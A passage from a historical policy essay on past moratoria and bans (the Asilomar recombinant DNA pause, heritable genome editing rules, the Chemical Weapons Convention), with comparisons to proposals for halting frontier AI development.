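Berg and his co-signatories asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plan to clone other animal DNA, and everything else could continue. The pause was to last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. They also wanted an international meeting early in 1975 and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

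The pause was voluntary, and most of the field carried on working. Within those limits, it seems to have succeeded. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records protests from many scientists but describes the pause as "universally observed". No inspectors were checking, so this means only that nobody is known to have broken it.

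Compliance was easier than it would be in most fields. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that only "a very tiny number of people" were doing this kind of work. Many of them knew one another, and many depended on the NIH, which the signatories had asked to get involved. The delay was also short, and a meeting was already expected. Because rivals had stopped too, a scientist who waited probably did not expect to be beaten to a discovery.

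There was no biotechnology industry to object, although commercial interest had started. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique. Cobb writes that Berg was horrified when he found out a few weeks before the international meeting. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out then, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. AI company staff who spoke about slowing down in 2026 could not avoid that suspicion, since their employers were already selling the technology.

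### Matching the laboratory to the risk

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, of whom 83 were from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers had invited people who were doing the research or thinking about it, along with experts on its hazards.

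By then the main question was how to restart the research. The participants agreed by a show of hands to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. Physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, would keep organisms in the laboratory. As a biological barrier, researchers would use strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside, which would limit the damage if any escaped. The levels below come from *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

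| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Cloning DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, safety cabinets, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Cloning DNA from animal viruses or mammals | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria |
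| High | Work that could create a severe danger to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Deferred | Cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or toxin genes | None considered good enough yet |

The scheme replaced a yes-or-no question with a scale, and scientists could move an experiment up or down it as they learned more. It also gave them a reason to develop safer, weakened bacteria, which would let them do more experiments in ordinary laboratories. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream had a workable proposal less than a year after the Berg letter. Researchers who want a halt on frontier AI have no agreed equivalent of a weakened bacterium, and without one it is hard to say what would allow work to resume.

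An NIH advisory committee, made up mostly of biomedical researchers, began meeting immediately after Asilomar and spent over a year turning the principles into detailed rules, which the NIH issued on 23 June 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and separate levels of biological containment. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the abstract of the NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, and they took effect the same day for the NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded.

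The guidelines were not law, but a scientist who ignored them risked losing grants, a serious threat when federal money paid for most of the research. In a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the advisory committee, gives this as one reason researchers were likely to comply. The NIH penalized Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, after he tried in 1980 to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without permission. The penalties affected his existing grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years.

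At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH support. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reports that other federal agencies later adopted them, which extended them to all federally funded work. They did not bind companies that used their own money, though some, including Genentech and Eli Lilly, voluntarily submitted proposals for review. Some grant holders also broke the rules. Yi notes that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, did so during the race to clone the insulin gene.

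### Cambridge takes up the issue

The scientists had kept control of the issue for two years when Harvard decided to build a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest containment level. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how the university announced a public meeting about the laboratory in the classified section of a Cambridge newspaper, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the laboratory. When a university committee reviewed the plan, scientists worried about safety invited a city councillor to watch, in effect seeking a more favourable venue for the dispute. A local weekly then ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", which a secretary put on the mayor's desk.

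The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had feuded with Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to ease a parking shortage. His supporters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where residents were used to other people deciding which hazards to put next to their homes. The city had no say in national research policy, but Massachusetts law gave it broad powers to prevent "causes of sickness". Once Vellucci treated recombinant DNA as a danger to public health, the council could act without asking the NIH.

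The council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. On 7 July it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months. Accounts differ on what the moratorium covered. Scheffler says it applied to all recombinant DNA work in the city. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that wanted a much broader ban, reported in *Current Opinion* (1976) that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments, and complained that less restricted work at Harvard and MIT continued. The group's version is more convincing, partly because the city asked its review board to look specifically at P3 research. The group also called it a "good faith" moratorium, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and MIT agreed to it at the council's request, so it may have been closer to a negotiated pause than an enforceable order.

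The city manager had to choose the review board's members. In a City of Cambridge (1976) letter to the council, the manager rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and experts without fixed views would be hard to find. The manager also rejected a balanced panel of supporters and opponents, expecting them to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. The board instead consisted of local residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a public health nurse. They met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day, and heard arguments from both sides like a jury.

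The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with extra safeguards. On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to pass the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Vellucci had wanted a ban but voted for the ordinance, which made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including private companies, and banned the most hazardous experiments. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and the possible closure of their laboratory. If the NIH later relaxed its rules for an experiment, a new city committee would have to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

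*Time* called these standards only slightly stricter than the federal ones, but scientists in Cambridge found them more burdensome than that. David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter and helped to organise Asilomar, complained to MIT's provost that the city was blocking experiments that the NIH allowed.

### Why Congress did not pass a law

Senator Edward Kennedy objected to the Asilomar process from the start because he believed that the scientists "were making public policy" in private, as *Germ Line Gene Editing* recounts. In 1975 he proposed a commission to study new scientific developments, but the bill failed. His much more ambitious 1977 bill would have created an 11-member national commission. Fields, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, reports that six members would have been non-biologists. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, the commission would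 have licensed and inspected laboratories, and violators could have faced fines of up to $10,000 a day. Representative Paul Rogers sponsored a bill in the House.

Neither bill would have imposed a halt. There was little disagreement about the safety rules, according to Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo from the House health subcommittee. Congress, the White House and the NIH all accepted that the NIH guidelines were sound and should apply to private as well as public work. They disagreed about who should enforce the rules and whether cities and states could set stricter ones.

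Many researchers had asked for a federal law. They wanted one national standard after local fears had interrupted some projects, and universities hoped it would override ordinances like Cambridge's. In an April 1977 letter to Kennedy, Stanford's genetics department complained that amendments had removed or sharply weakened this protection from local rules (Stanford University, 1977). Researchers might now have to repeat the same argument about safety in every town. Harvard withdrew its support for the Rogers bill after an amendment softened the bill's language on federal standards, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Environmental and public-interest groups lobbied just as hard to keep local powers.

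Scientists were also less worried than they had been in 1974. Walter Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of the people who first raised the alarm had concluded from new findings that they could do the work "in absolute safety", and were now lobbying against the strictest parts of Kennedy's bill. A few years of research could not establish absolute safety. Their change of mind still weakened the case for regulation, because it had rested on their concern and no accident had occurred to support it without them. Legislators who wanted a strong law had to argue that the danger was greater than the scientists who first warned of it now believed.

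According to Zimmerman, the bills stalled before reaching the floor because members of Congress proposed so many amendments on administrative details. Zimmerman was promoting a simpler replacement, so had a reason to present the dispute as one that better drafting could fix. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes a deeper disagreement, in which some legislators wanted strong penalties, some trusted scientists to regulate themselves and others preferred to leave the matter to local governments.

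The replacement would have applied the NIH safety rules to everyone for two years while a commission studied the longer term. Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, called it "the most promising solution yet proposed". Local governments could have set stricter rules only if they were necessary to protect health or the environment. A House committee approved a bill with that condition in March 1978, and Harvard's lobbyists were pleased with it. *Playing to Win* reported rumours that Kennedy's next bill would not override local rules at all. Congress never passed either version. The Carter administration had also considered using an existing law on communicable diseases to extend the guidelines, but officials worried that this would set a precedent for regulating other activities.

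Fear of foreign competition, now a standard argument against slowing AI, does not appear in Zimmerman's explanation. Scientists could take their work abroad. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, worried about delays under Cambridge's rules, did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare research site. But other industrialised countries were adopting controls too. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped to develop guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. These controls probably made it harder to argue that American rules would let other countries take over the field.

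By 1978 the case for a law was also weaker because much of the research already had rules. The bills were originally meant to cover private companies, which those rules left out, and still few companies were doing this research.

### How the rules faded, and where they lasted

The NIH found it harder to relax the guidelines than to issue them. Walters thinks their main fault was that they had no clear revision procedure, so any proposal to loosen them could look like a breach. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the original concerns and organise Asilomar, feared that the advisory committee was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulator. After further delays, the NIH relaxed the rules quickly in the early 1980s, and other countries did much the same. By about 1982 local institutions were handling what little oversight remained. Walters estimates that the episode set the research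 back by two or three years at most.

Some of the Asilomar organisers wanted to go further and abolish the committee they had asked for. Fredrickson kept it, partly to reassure the public, and it later reviewed experiments in human gene therapy. This fits Downs's observation that institutions tend to outlive the alarm that created them, although most of the committee's original restrictions disappeared.

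By 1979 Cambridge's oversight committee had lost too many members to enforce the city's recombinant DNA rules, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 one. Biogen prompted the city to revive the rules when it wanted to open a laboratory near Harvard and MIT. Neighbouring towns had no settled rules, and Biogen's managers preferred strict rules to unpredictable ones, reasoning that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought". After negotiating with the company, the council passed a revised ordinance in April 1981.

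Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to a meeting about it, the city refused a permit, and the company eventually settled in Cambridge as well. Vellucci, by then interested in the tax revenue, told the company's chief executive before a public hearing, "I'm going to roast you", but added that the company was welcome. According to Scheffler, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA by 2024, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

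Cambridge's rules survived because companies found them useful and because the rules regulated the work without stopping it. A company would be very unlikely to lobby to revive the moratorium.

### Responsible restraint or a narrow question

Walters considers Asilomar a prudent response to what scientists knew at the time. They raised a danger before it had hurt anyone, accepted a delay in their own work and relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. The caution was reasonable even though the feared accidents never happened, because nobody could have known in 1974 that they wouldn't.

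Critics such as Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar who sat on the Cambridge review board, and the historian Susan Wright have concentrated on who made the decisions. Yi summarises their complaint, which other scholars share, as an objection to an overly technocratic view of risk. The organisers asked how to contain organisms in a laboratory, and molecular biologists were the natural people to answer. They would have had no special authority on questions the organisers did not ask, such as who should profit from genetic engineering or whether anyone should use it on human beings. Much of the public was interested in those questions. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, finds that people often saw recombinant DNA as a step towards redesigning humans, even though the researchers had different aims.

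The NIH then began overseeing research that it also funded, which somewhat resembled the policy monopoly in nuclear power. Walters accepts that there are good theoretical arguments for separating the two roles, but thinks the NIH did both reasonably well, partly because its committee met in public and added members from outside science in 1978.

Both readings can be right. A group of specialists could agree in four days because they had kept the question narrow, which meant leaving out the larger questions. The Cambridge review board is the closest thing to a test of what outsiders would have decided, and its members reached conclusions similar to the NIH's. That should have reassured scientists who feared the public. It is weaker evidence against the critics, because the city had asked the board only about health, and its members considered the "philosophical issues" outside their task.

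Scholars and scientists returned to this argument for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this kind of self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually breeds distrust. Cobb notes that the participants in 1975 left out biological weapons, among other topics. The scientists' agreement did not bind their governments. The treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after Asilomar, yet members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret weapons programme.

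The organisers of the anniversary meeting, also held at Asilomar, tried to correct the narrowness of the first. They brought together about 300 people from six continents, including social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous communities, to discuss subjects from AI to synthetic cells. The participants produced 27 statements, each needing support from only a tenth of those present, but no common set of rules. Imperiale also thinks that people other than researchers should have a say, but doubts that a meeting like the original could happen again now that the tools are cheap and widespread.

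Cobb argues that people need to debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, because large financial interests soon make it very difficult to restrict. Cobb thinks this has already happened with AI. The scientists who paused their experiments in 1974 did so about two years ahead of the industry. Boyer, who had signed the Berg letter, co-founded Genentech in 1976.

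## Heritable genome editing: national bans without a global moratorium

Biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 before any government had made a rule, whereas many governments acted on heritable genome editing before scientists did. Scientists and ethicists called for an international moratorium on heritable genome editing in 2015, 2019 and 2025 but never got one. By 2020, however, at least 75 countries prohibited the practice.

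### Changes that descendants inherit

Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen point. CRISPR, a technique that emerged around 2012, made it much more precise and efficient. Doctors can use it to treat a disease by editing a patient's body cells, such as those that make blood. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in December 2023. Patients' children do not inherit the change and, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes, can still inherit the original mutation.

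Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell that a clinic then uses to start a pregnancy. The child may carry the change in every cell and pass it on to later generations. If the editing tool alters the wrong piece of DNA, later generations may inherit that mistake too. Scientists also edit embryos in the laboratory without implanting them, and governments disagree much more about this research than about heritable editing.

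### The warnings of 2015

In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China reported the first editing of human embryos. The team tried to correct the gene behind an inherited blood disease, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, write that some Western scientists condemned the experiment, while the Harvard biologist George Daley noted that it had kept to the accepted 14-day limit on embryo research. There was much less disagreement about using edited embryos to make children. Francis Collins, director of the NIH, wrote that people viewed this "almost universally as a line that should not be crossed". The Center for Genetics and Society welcomed his statement in *NIH Statement on Gene Editing Highlights Need for Stronger US Stance*.

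A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium the same year, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. In December, the American, British and Chinese science academies held the first international summit on human genome editing, in Washington. Its organising committee wanted laboratory research to continue, including on embryos, but opposed using edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was a consensus in favour. The committee's statement represented only its own members' views and was not binding.

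The American academies softened this position in 2017. They suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for certain serious diseases under strict oversight. They neither called for a moratorium nor proposed that such editing begin. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of statements from around the world, found that few other groups went that far and that most opposed heritable editing for the time being.

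### The birth of edited twins

In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and the experiment was meant to disable the gene CCR5, whose protein the virus uses to infect cells.

No international moratorium covered He Jiankui's experiment. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade it, but Zou and colleagues note that violating them carried no specific charge or sentence. According to Scientific American, He Jiankui maintained that the work had followed the best practices in the American academies' 2017 report. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison under a general law against practising medicine without a licence.

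The announcement was close to a textbook focusing event, with two identifiable children who might have been harmed. Specialists had been discussing restraint for three years and were meeting in Hong Kong that week. If a scandal were enough to produce a global moratorium, this one should have produced one.

### A moratorium or a set of standards

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit called the claim "deeply disturbing" and said that the risks were still too great for clinical trials. But, as *An epic scientific misadventure* (2018) reported, they did not ask for a moratorium. They thought it was time to define a "translational pathway", the tests and oversight researchers would need before starting a trial.

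Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others wanted something firmer. In March 2019 they published a call in *Nature* to "adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing". Zhang and Charpentier were among the main inventors of CRISPR, and the Los Angeles Times (2019) presented the call as an admission that earlier warnings had not been clear or emphatic enough. Under the proposal:

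- governments would voluntarily agree to approve no heritable editing for a fixed period, which BuzzFeed News' *Genetically Engineered Babies Should Be Off-Limits For 5 Years* gave as five years;
- after that, a country could allow a particular use only if it had given notice and consulted other countries, publicly assessed whether the use was justified, and established that its own society broadly agreed;
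- an international body would oversee how countries applied the technology.

The proposed moratorium would have let laboratory research and the treatment of body cells continue, as Getz and Dellaire explain in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* (2019). Collins backed the idea at once, and the NIH said a moratorium should take effect "immediately", according to Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019).

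The plan was milder than the word "moratorium" suggests. Each country would have kept the right to decide for itself, and one that broke its promise would have faced no penalty beyond embarrassment. These terms should have made the plan easier for governments to accept, but they also left unclear what it would add in countries that already banned heritable editing.

BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* reported the objection that a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, who had worked in secret and against a clear scientific consensus. This is probably true of a moratorium declared without penalties. But the objection applies at least as strongly to voluntary standards, since He Jiankui claimed to have met the existing ones.

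Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, make a fuller case against both a moratorium and early legislation. They expect researchers to move to countries with looser rules, and worry that broad restrictions would discourage useful work in neighbouring fields. They also argue that laws are hard to update once politicians have taken sides, and that a treaty, if countries could agree on one at all, could be out of date before enough of them had ratified it. When the United Nations tried to agree on human cloning, many of the countries that refused to support its declaration had scientists whose research it would have affected. Kaan and colleagues would rather have specialists keep revising shared norms, and have journals, funders, universities and fertility clinics enforce them by refusing to publish, pay for or offer unacceptable work.

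This resembles how the NIH once enforced its recombinant DNA guidelines through grants. It would do less to stop a private clinic that does not need grants or care about publishing.

The main scientific bodies chose to develop standards rather than back a moratorium. The American academies and Britain's Royal Society set up a commission, whose 2020 report described how a country might approve heritable editing in limited circumstances. In 2021, a World Health Organization committee proposed a framework for governing all human genome editing, and the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Within three years of the scandal, several organisations that governments would consult were working out how the practice might begin. A minister proposing a moratorium could not have said that the specialists agreed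 on one. Collins supported a moratorium, but as the head of a research agency he could not commit his country to an international agreement.

### Bans that already existed

Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky, Katie Hasson and Timothy Krahn read 126 policy documents and found that 96 of the 106 countries they looked at had some policy relevant to human genome editing, although much of the debate had proceeded as if there were few rules. They published the results in October 2020. The counts below cover those 96 countries and come from the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, an account by one of the researchers.

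| Policy | Editing to start a pregnancy | Editing in the laboratory only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| No policy on this use | 18 | 56 |

Of the 78 countries with a policy on heritable editing, 75 prohibited it and none allowed it. Darnovsky concluded in the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* that "a global agreement could be within reach". The centre campaigns for tighter control of these technologies, but the research team published its documents and classifications, so others can check them.

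The figures cover written policies, which may differ from what countries would enforce. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn acknowledge in *Response to Levrier* (2021) that they did not try to predict how courts might rule on future cases. China was among the 70 countries with an outright prohibition, although it had not yet made heritable editing a specific crime. Kaan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 18 countries that found some bans vague and others incomplete.

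Several European and Commonwealth countries had put embryo editing under their fertility treatment laws. Britain passed its law in 1990, more than twenty years before CRISPR, and gave a specialist regulator control over what clinics may do with embryos. The Oviedo Convention, a binding European treaty, also prohibits heritable editing, and the Center for Genetics and Society says 29 countries have signed it. Governments that adopted such rules early did not have to take the technique away from anyone, because nobody could use it yet.

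### What the scandal changed

The clearest legal effect was in China, where the experiment had taken place. A new article of the Civil Code in May 2020 covered research on human genes and embryos. In December the legislature amended the Criminal Law to make implanting an edited human embryo a crime. The government also set up a national ethics committee for science. Academic interest lasted longer than it often does after a scandal. Zou and colleagues counted fewer than 10 articles on the ethics and regulation of human genome editing in China's largest academic database in 2015, 205 in 2019, and more than 150 in 2023.

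He Jiankui's experiment embarrassed the Chinese government because it took place in China, which gave the government a strong reason to act, and it could do so by amending its own laws. Other governments could condemn He without changing anything. The experiment had very different effects in different countries, as nuclear accidents did.

Worldwide condemnation of the first experiment did not end scientific interest in heritable genome editing. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced a plan to implant embryos with an edited CCR5 gene, as Discover's *NIH Director on Human Gene Editing* reported, and he later switched to a gene linked to inherited deafness. He did not go ahead, because the Russian authorities had not given approval, so a national regulator's permission mattered more here than the worldwide condemnation.

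### The American ban in a spending bill

The United States restricts heritable editing through a rider, a condition that Congress attaches to a bill about something else, rather than through a permanent law. Representative Robert Aderholt, a Republican from Alabama, proposed it in 2015, three years before the scandal, for the bill that would fund the government in 2016. *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*, from the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute, called it the only new "pro-life item" in the bill.

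Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological treatment on people in the United States must first apply to the FDA. The rider stops the agency from spending money to receive an application for research that creates or modifies a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change, and says that no such application can take effect, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026). The FDA therefore cannot approve a trial, however good the evidence is. The rider doesn't cover privately funded laboratory work that never leads to a pregnancy. A separate rider, dating from 1996, bars federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos.

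A stand-alone ban would have needed its own vote, but Congress has to pass spending bills to fund the government. Members who dislike one clause usually have to accept it or oppose the whole bill, and most will not fight over a few lines that affect no existing business. Nita Lowey, the Democrat who chaired the House Appropriations Committee in 2019, complained that Congress had first added the rider without debate, when the committees that normally set health policy should have considered it.

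Attaching a ban to a spending bill avoids many of the obstacles that usually stop a proposal between discussion and adoption. But the ban expires with the funding, so Congress has to renew it every year. In May 2019, six months after He Jiankui's announcement, a House subcommittee left the rider out. The Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?* attributes the challenge to scientists, patient advocates and bioethicists who wanted to allow three-person IVF, which could let women with certain mitochondrial diseases have genetically related children without passing on the disease. The rider did not distinguish between that procedure and CRISPR.

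The full committee restored the rider on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democrat and breast cancer survivor, said she carried a mutation that her children might have inherited and wanted research that could remove it from the family. Aderholt told the committee that embryo editing had "too many unknowns", as Scientific American reported. Sanford Bishop, the subcommittee chair who had removed the rider, now accepted it as a safeguard until other committees acted. The committee approved the rider by voice vote, in a $24.3 billion bill for agriculture, food and drugs. The scandal probably helped save the rider by making its removal look reckless, but it did not lead Congress to replace the rider with a permanent law.

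By 2026 the rider, the main American barrier to edited babies, was ten years old. The House's spending bill for 2027 included it as Section 734. Congress did not finish that budget in time and passed a stopgap, which President Trump signed on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the FY2027 CR Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Section by Section*, the stopgap keeps the conditions of the 2026 spending laws until 11 December unless a full-year law replaces it sooner. In early December the rider still depended on this stopgap.

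The rider will probably survive, because legislators start from the previous year's text and the clause stays unless someone removes it. An expiry date is evidently less of a weakness when renewal is routine and a permanent agency applies the rule. Campaigners for an AI halt could not simply copy this method, because the rider closes an existing approval process and American AI developers need no comparable federal approval before they train a system.

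### Companies and a third call for a moratorium

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They had held a conference in Washington that March with scientists, bioethicists and religious representatives. ISCT (2025) gave three reasons: too little evidence of safety, few medical uses as other treatments improved, and no worldwide ethical consensus.

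These groups represent many of the people who develop treatments for body cells. They had commercial as well as ethical reasons for caution. Another scandal could damage public trust in their own work, and most of them would lose little from a moratorium on heritable editing. An industry gives up much less when it asks for limits on a neighbouring activity than when it asks for limits on its main product.

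In November 2025, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call, citing news of commercial efforts to normalize the practice and rejecting the argument that the technology was ready. Origin Genomics, a New York startup led by Cathy Tie, is one of the companies now working on heritable editing. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company is testing its technology on cells and hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

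The science has improved too. *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (The Irish Times, June 2026) described experiments on human embryos with base editing, a newer technique that often works better than earlier CRISPR methods. Doctors used it in 2025 to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder. Government policy has moved less, although Zou and colleagues find South Africa's 2024 guidelines more encouraging than other countries' rules. China's 2024 guidelines call any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible" for now, but set out conditions under which the government might consider it later.

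### Was restraint easy?

A sceptic could dismiss the 75 national prohibitions as bans on something hardly anyone wanted. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease have other options, such as having a clinic test their embryos and implant an unaffected one. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, list "lack of medical need" first among their reasons for waiting at least ten more years.

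The survey supports the sceptic's view that countries were willing to ban heritable editing because there was little demand for it. It found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, but only 23 prohibited editing embryos in the laboratory, which uses the same techniques and offends many of the same religious beliefs. Scientists already wanted to do the laboratory research, and governments hoped to benefit from it. The difference may also arise because many people who accept embryo research object to making a child from an edited embryo. But in the cloning negotiations, too, countries were more reluctant to accept limits when their own scientists were already doing the work.

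Moral disapproval helped because people with different politics, including different views on abortion, could support the same rule. Aderholt's rider, which bars the FDA from considering applications for gene-edited babies, came from the anti-abortion movement, while the Center for Genetics and Society defended it by pointing to America's history of eugenics.

Even under these favourable conditions, a fairly small group with a specific medical need persuaded a subcommittee to drop the American rule, and widespread disapproval did not stop He Jiankui. The conditions were enough for bans that each country could adopt and change alone, but not for governments to commit to one another in a global moratorium.

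Those conditions may not last. If editing becomes safe and reliable, more parents will want it, investors will have more to lose from a ban, and legislators will hear objections from both. A proposed halt on AI would already draw similar objections from its users and investors.

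## Chemical weapons: how a ban was negotiated and ratified

Governments made a global commitment on chemical weapons, which they never did on heritable genome editing. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans all chemical weapons, requires members to destroy their stocks and lets international inspectors verify compliance. Diplomats in Geneva had put the subject on their agenda in 1968. The United States proposed much of the treaty, but its Senate approved it only five days before it took effect.

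### A ban on use but not possession

After armies used poison gas in the First World War, governments agreed to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol outlawed the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*, so countries could keep making and storing them. Many also reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. These reservations turned the protocol into a promise not to use gas first, according to Krepon, Smithson and Parachini's *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). A government that expected to need gas for retaliation had a reason to stockpile it, which gave its rivals a reason to do the same.

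The United States did not ratify the protocol in the 1920s, and President Truman withdrew it from the Senate in 1947, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*. When the country finally ratified the protocol, it kept the right to retaliate in kind. *Chemical Weapons*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), estimates that about 25 countries were developing chemical weapons by the 1970s and 1980s.

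The protocol was still worth having. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) credits it with sustaining the norm against chemical and biological weapons through decades of serious challenges. Gas attacks were already accepted as wrong, so the later treaty's negotiators had to persuade governments only to give up the means of carrying them out.

### Why the talks took so long

Inspection was a major obstacle. Many of the chemicals used to make weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so a government could hide a weapons programme in a commercial plant. The United States wanted inspectors to visit sites, and the Soviet Union resisted. In November 1983 the Americans held a workshop at a weapons-destruction plant in Utah to show how inspectors could check the work. Fifty diplomats from 30 countries came, but a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists records that the Soviet Union and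 all its Warsaw Pact allies except Romania declined to attend.

The following April, Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, but negotiators used it as the basis for a "rolling text", which they revised whenever they agreed on a point. They therefore had a detailed proposal years before the two superpowers were ready to sign one.

In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted challenge inspections, in which one country can demand to inspect a suspicious site in another and the other cannot refuse. Two months later the Soviet Union let foreign delegations visit its chemical weapons base at Shikhany. As the Cold War eased, the superpowers began to settle chemical weapons issues directly with each other. In June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and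 destroy stocks.

Iraq had meanwhile shown how little the Geneva Protocol could prevent. It used gas against Iran in their war of the 1980s, and in 1988 it gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands. These attacks made the danger hard to dismiss, but the dates suggest they did not produce the treaty on their own. Iraq was already using gas when the Soviet Union rejected the 1984 draft. The main Soviet concession on inspections came before Halabja, and negotiators took four years after the attack to finish the text.

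During the 1991 Gulf War, American troops were within reach of Iraq's chemical weapons. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney promised an "overwhelming and devastating" response to any gas attack, which the United States could deliver without using gas itself. In May 1991, less than three months after the fighting stopped, Bush announced that the country would give up chemical weapons for any purpose, including retaliation. His administration also dropped its demand for inspections "any time, anywhere". The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against the treaty, criticised these concessions but acknowledged that they put the talks "on the fast track".

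A government risks nothing by demanding a right of inspection that its rival is sure to refuse. Once the Soviet Union had accepted the principle of inspection, American officials probably had to think harder about foreign inspectors at their own defence plants, which would help explain why they retreated on the issue.

Australia offered a compromise draft in March 1992, the German chairman of the talks issued a complete text in June, and the Conference on Disarmament adopted the treaty on 3 September. In January 1993, 130 countries signed it within two days, according to ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections.

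### What the treaty offered wary governments

Members of the treaty promise never to develop, produce, acquire, store, transfer or use chemical weapons. A government could easily make this promise but would be foolish to rely on a rival's. The treaty's main provisions address the reasons a government might have had for staying out.

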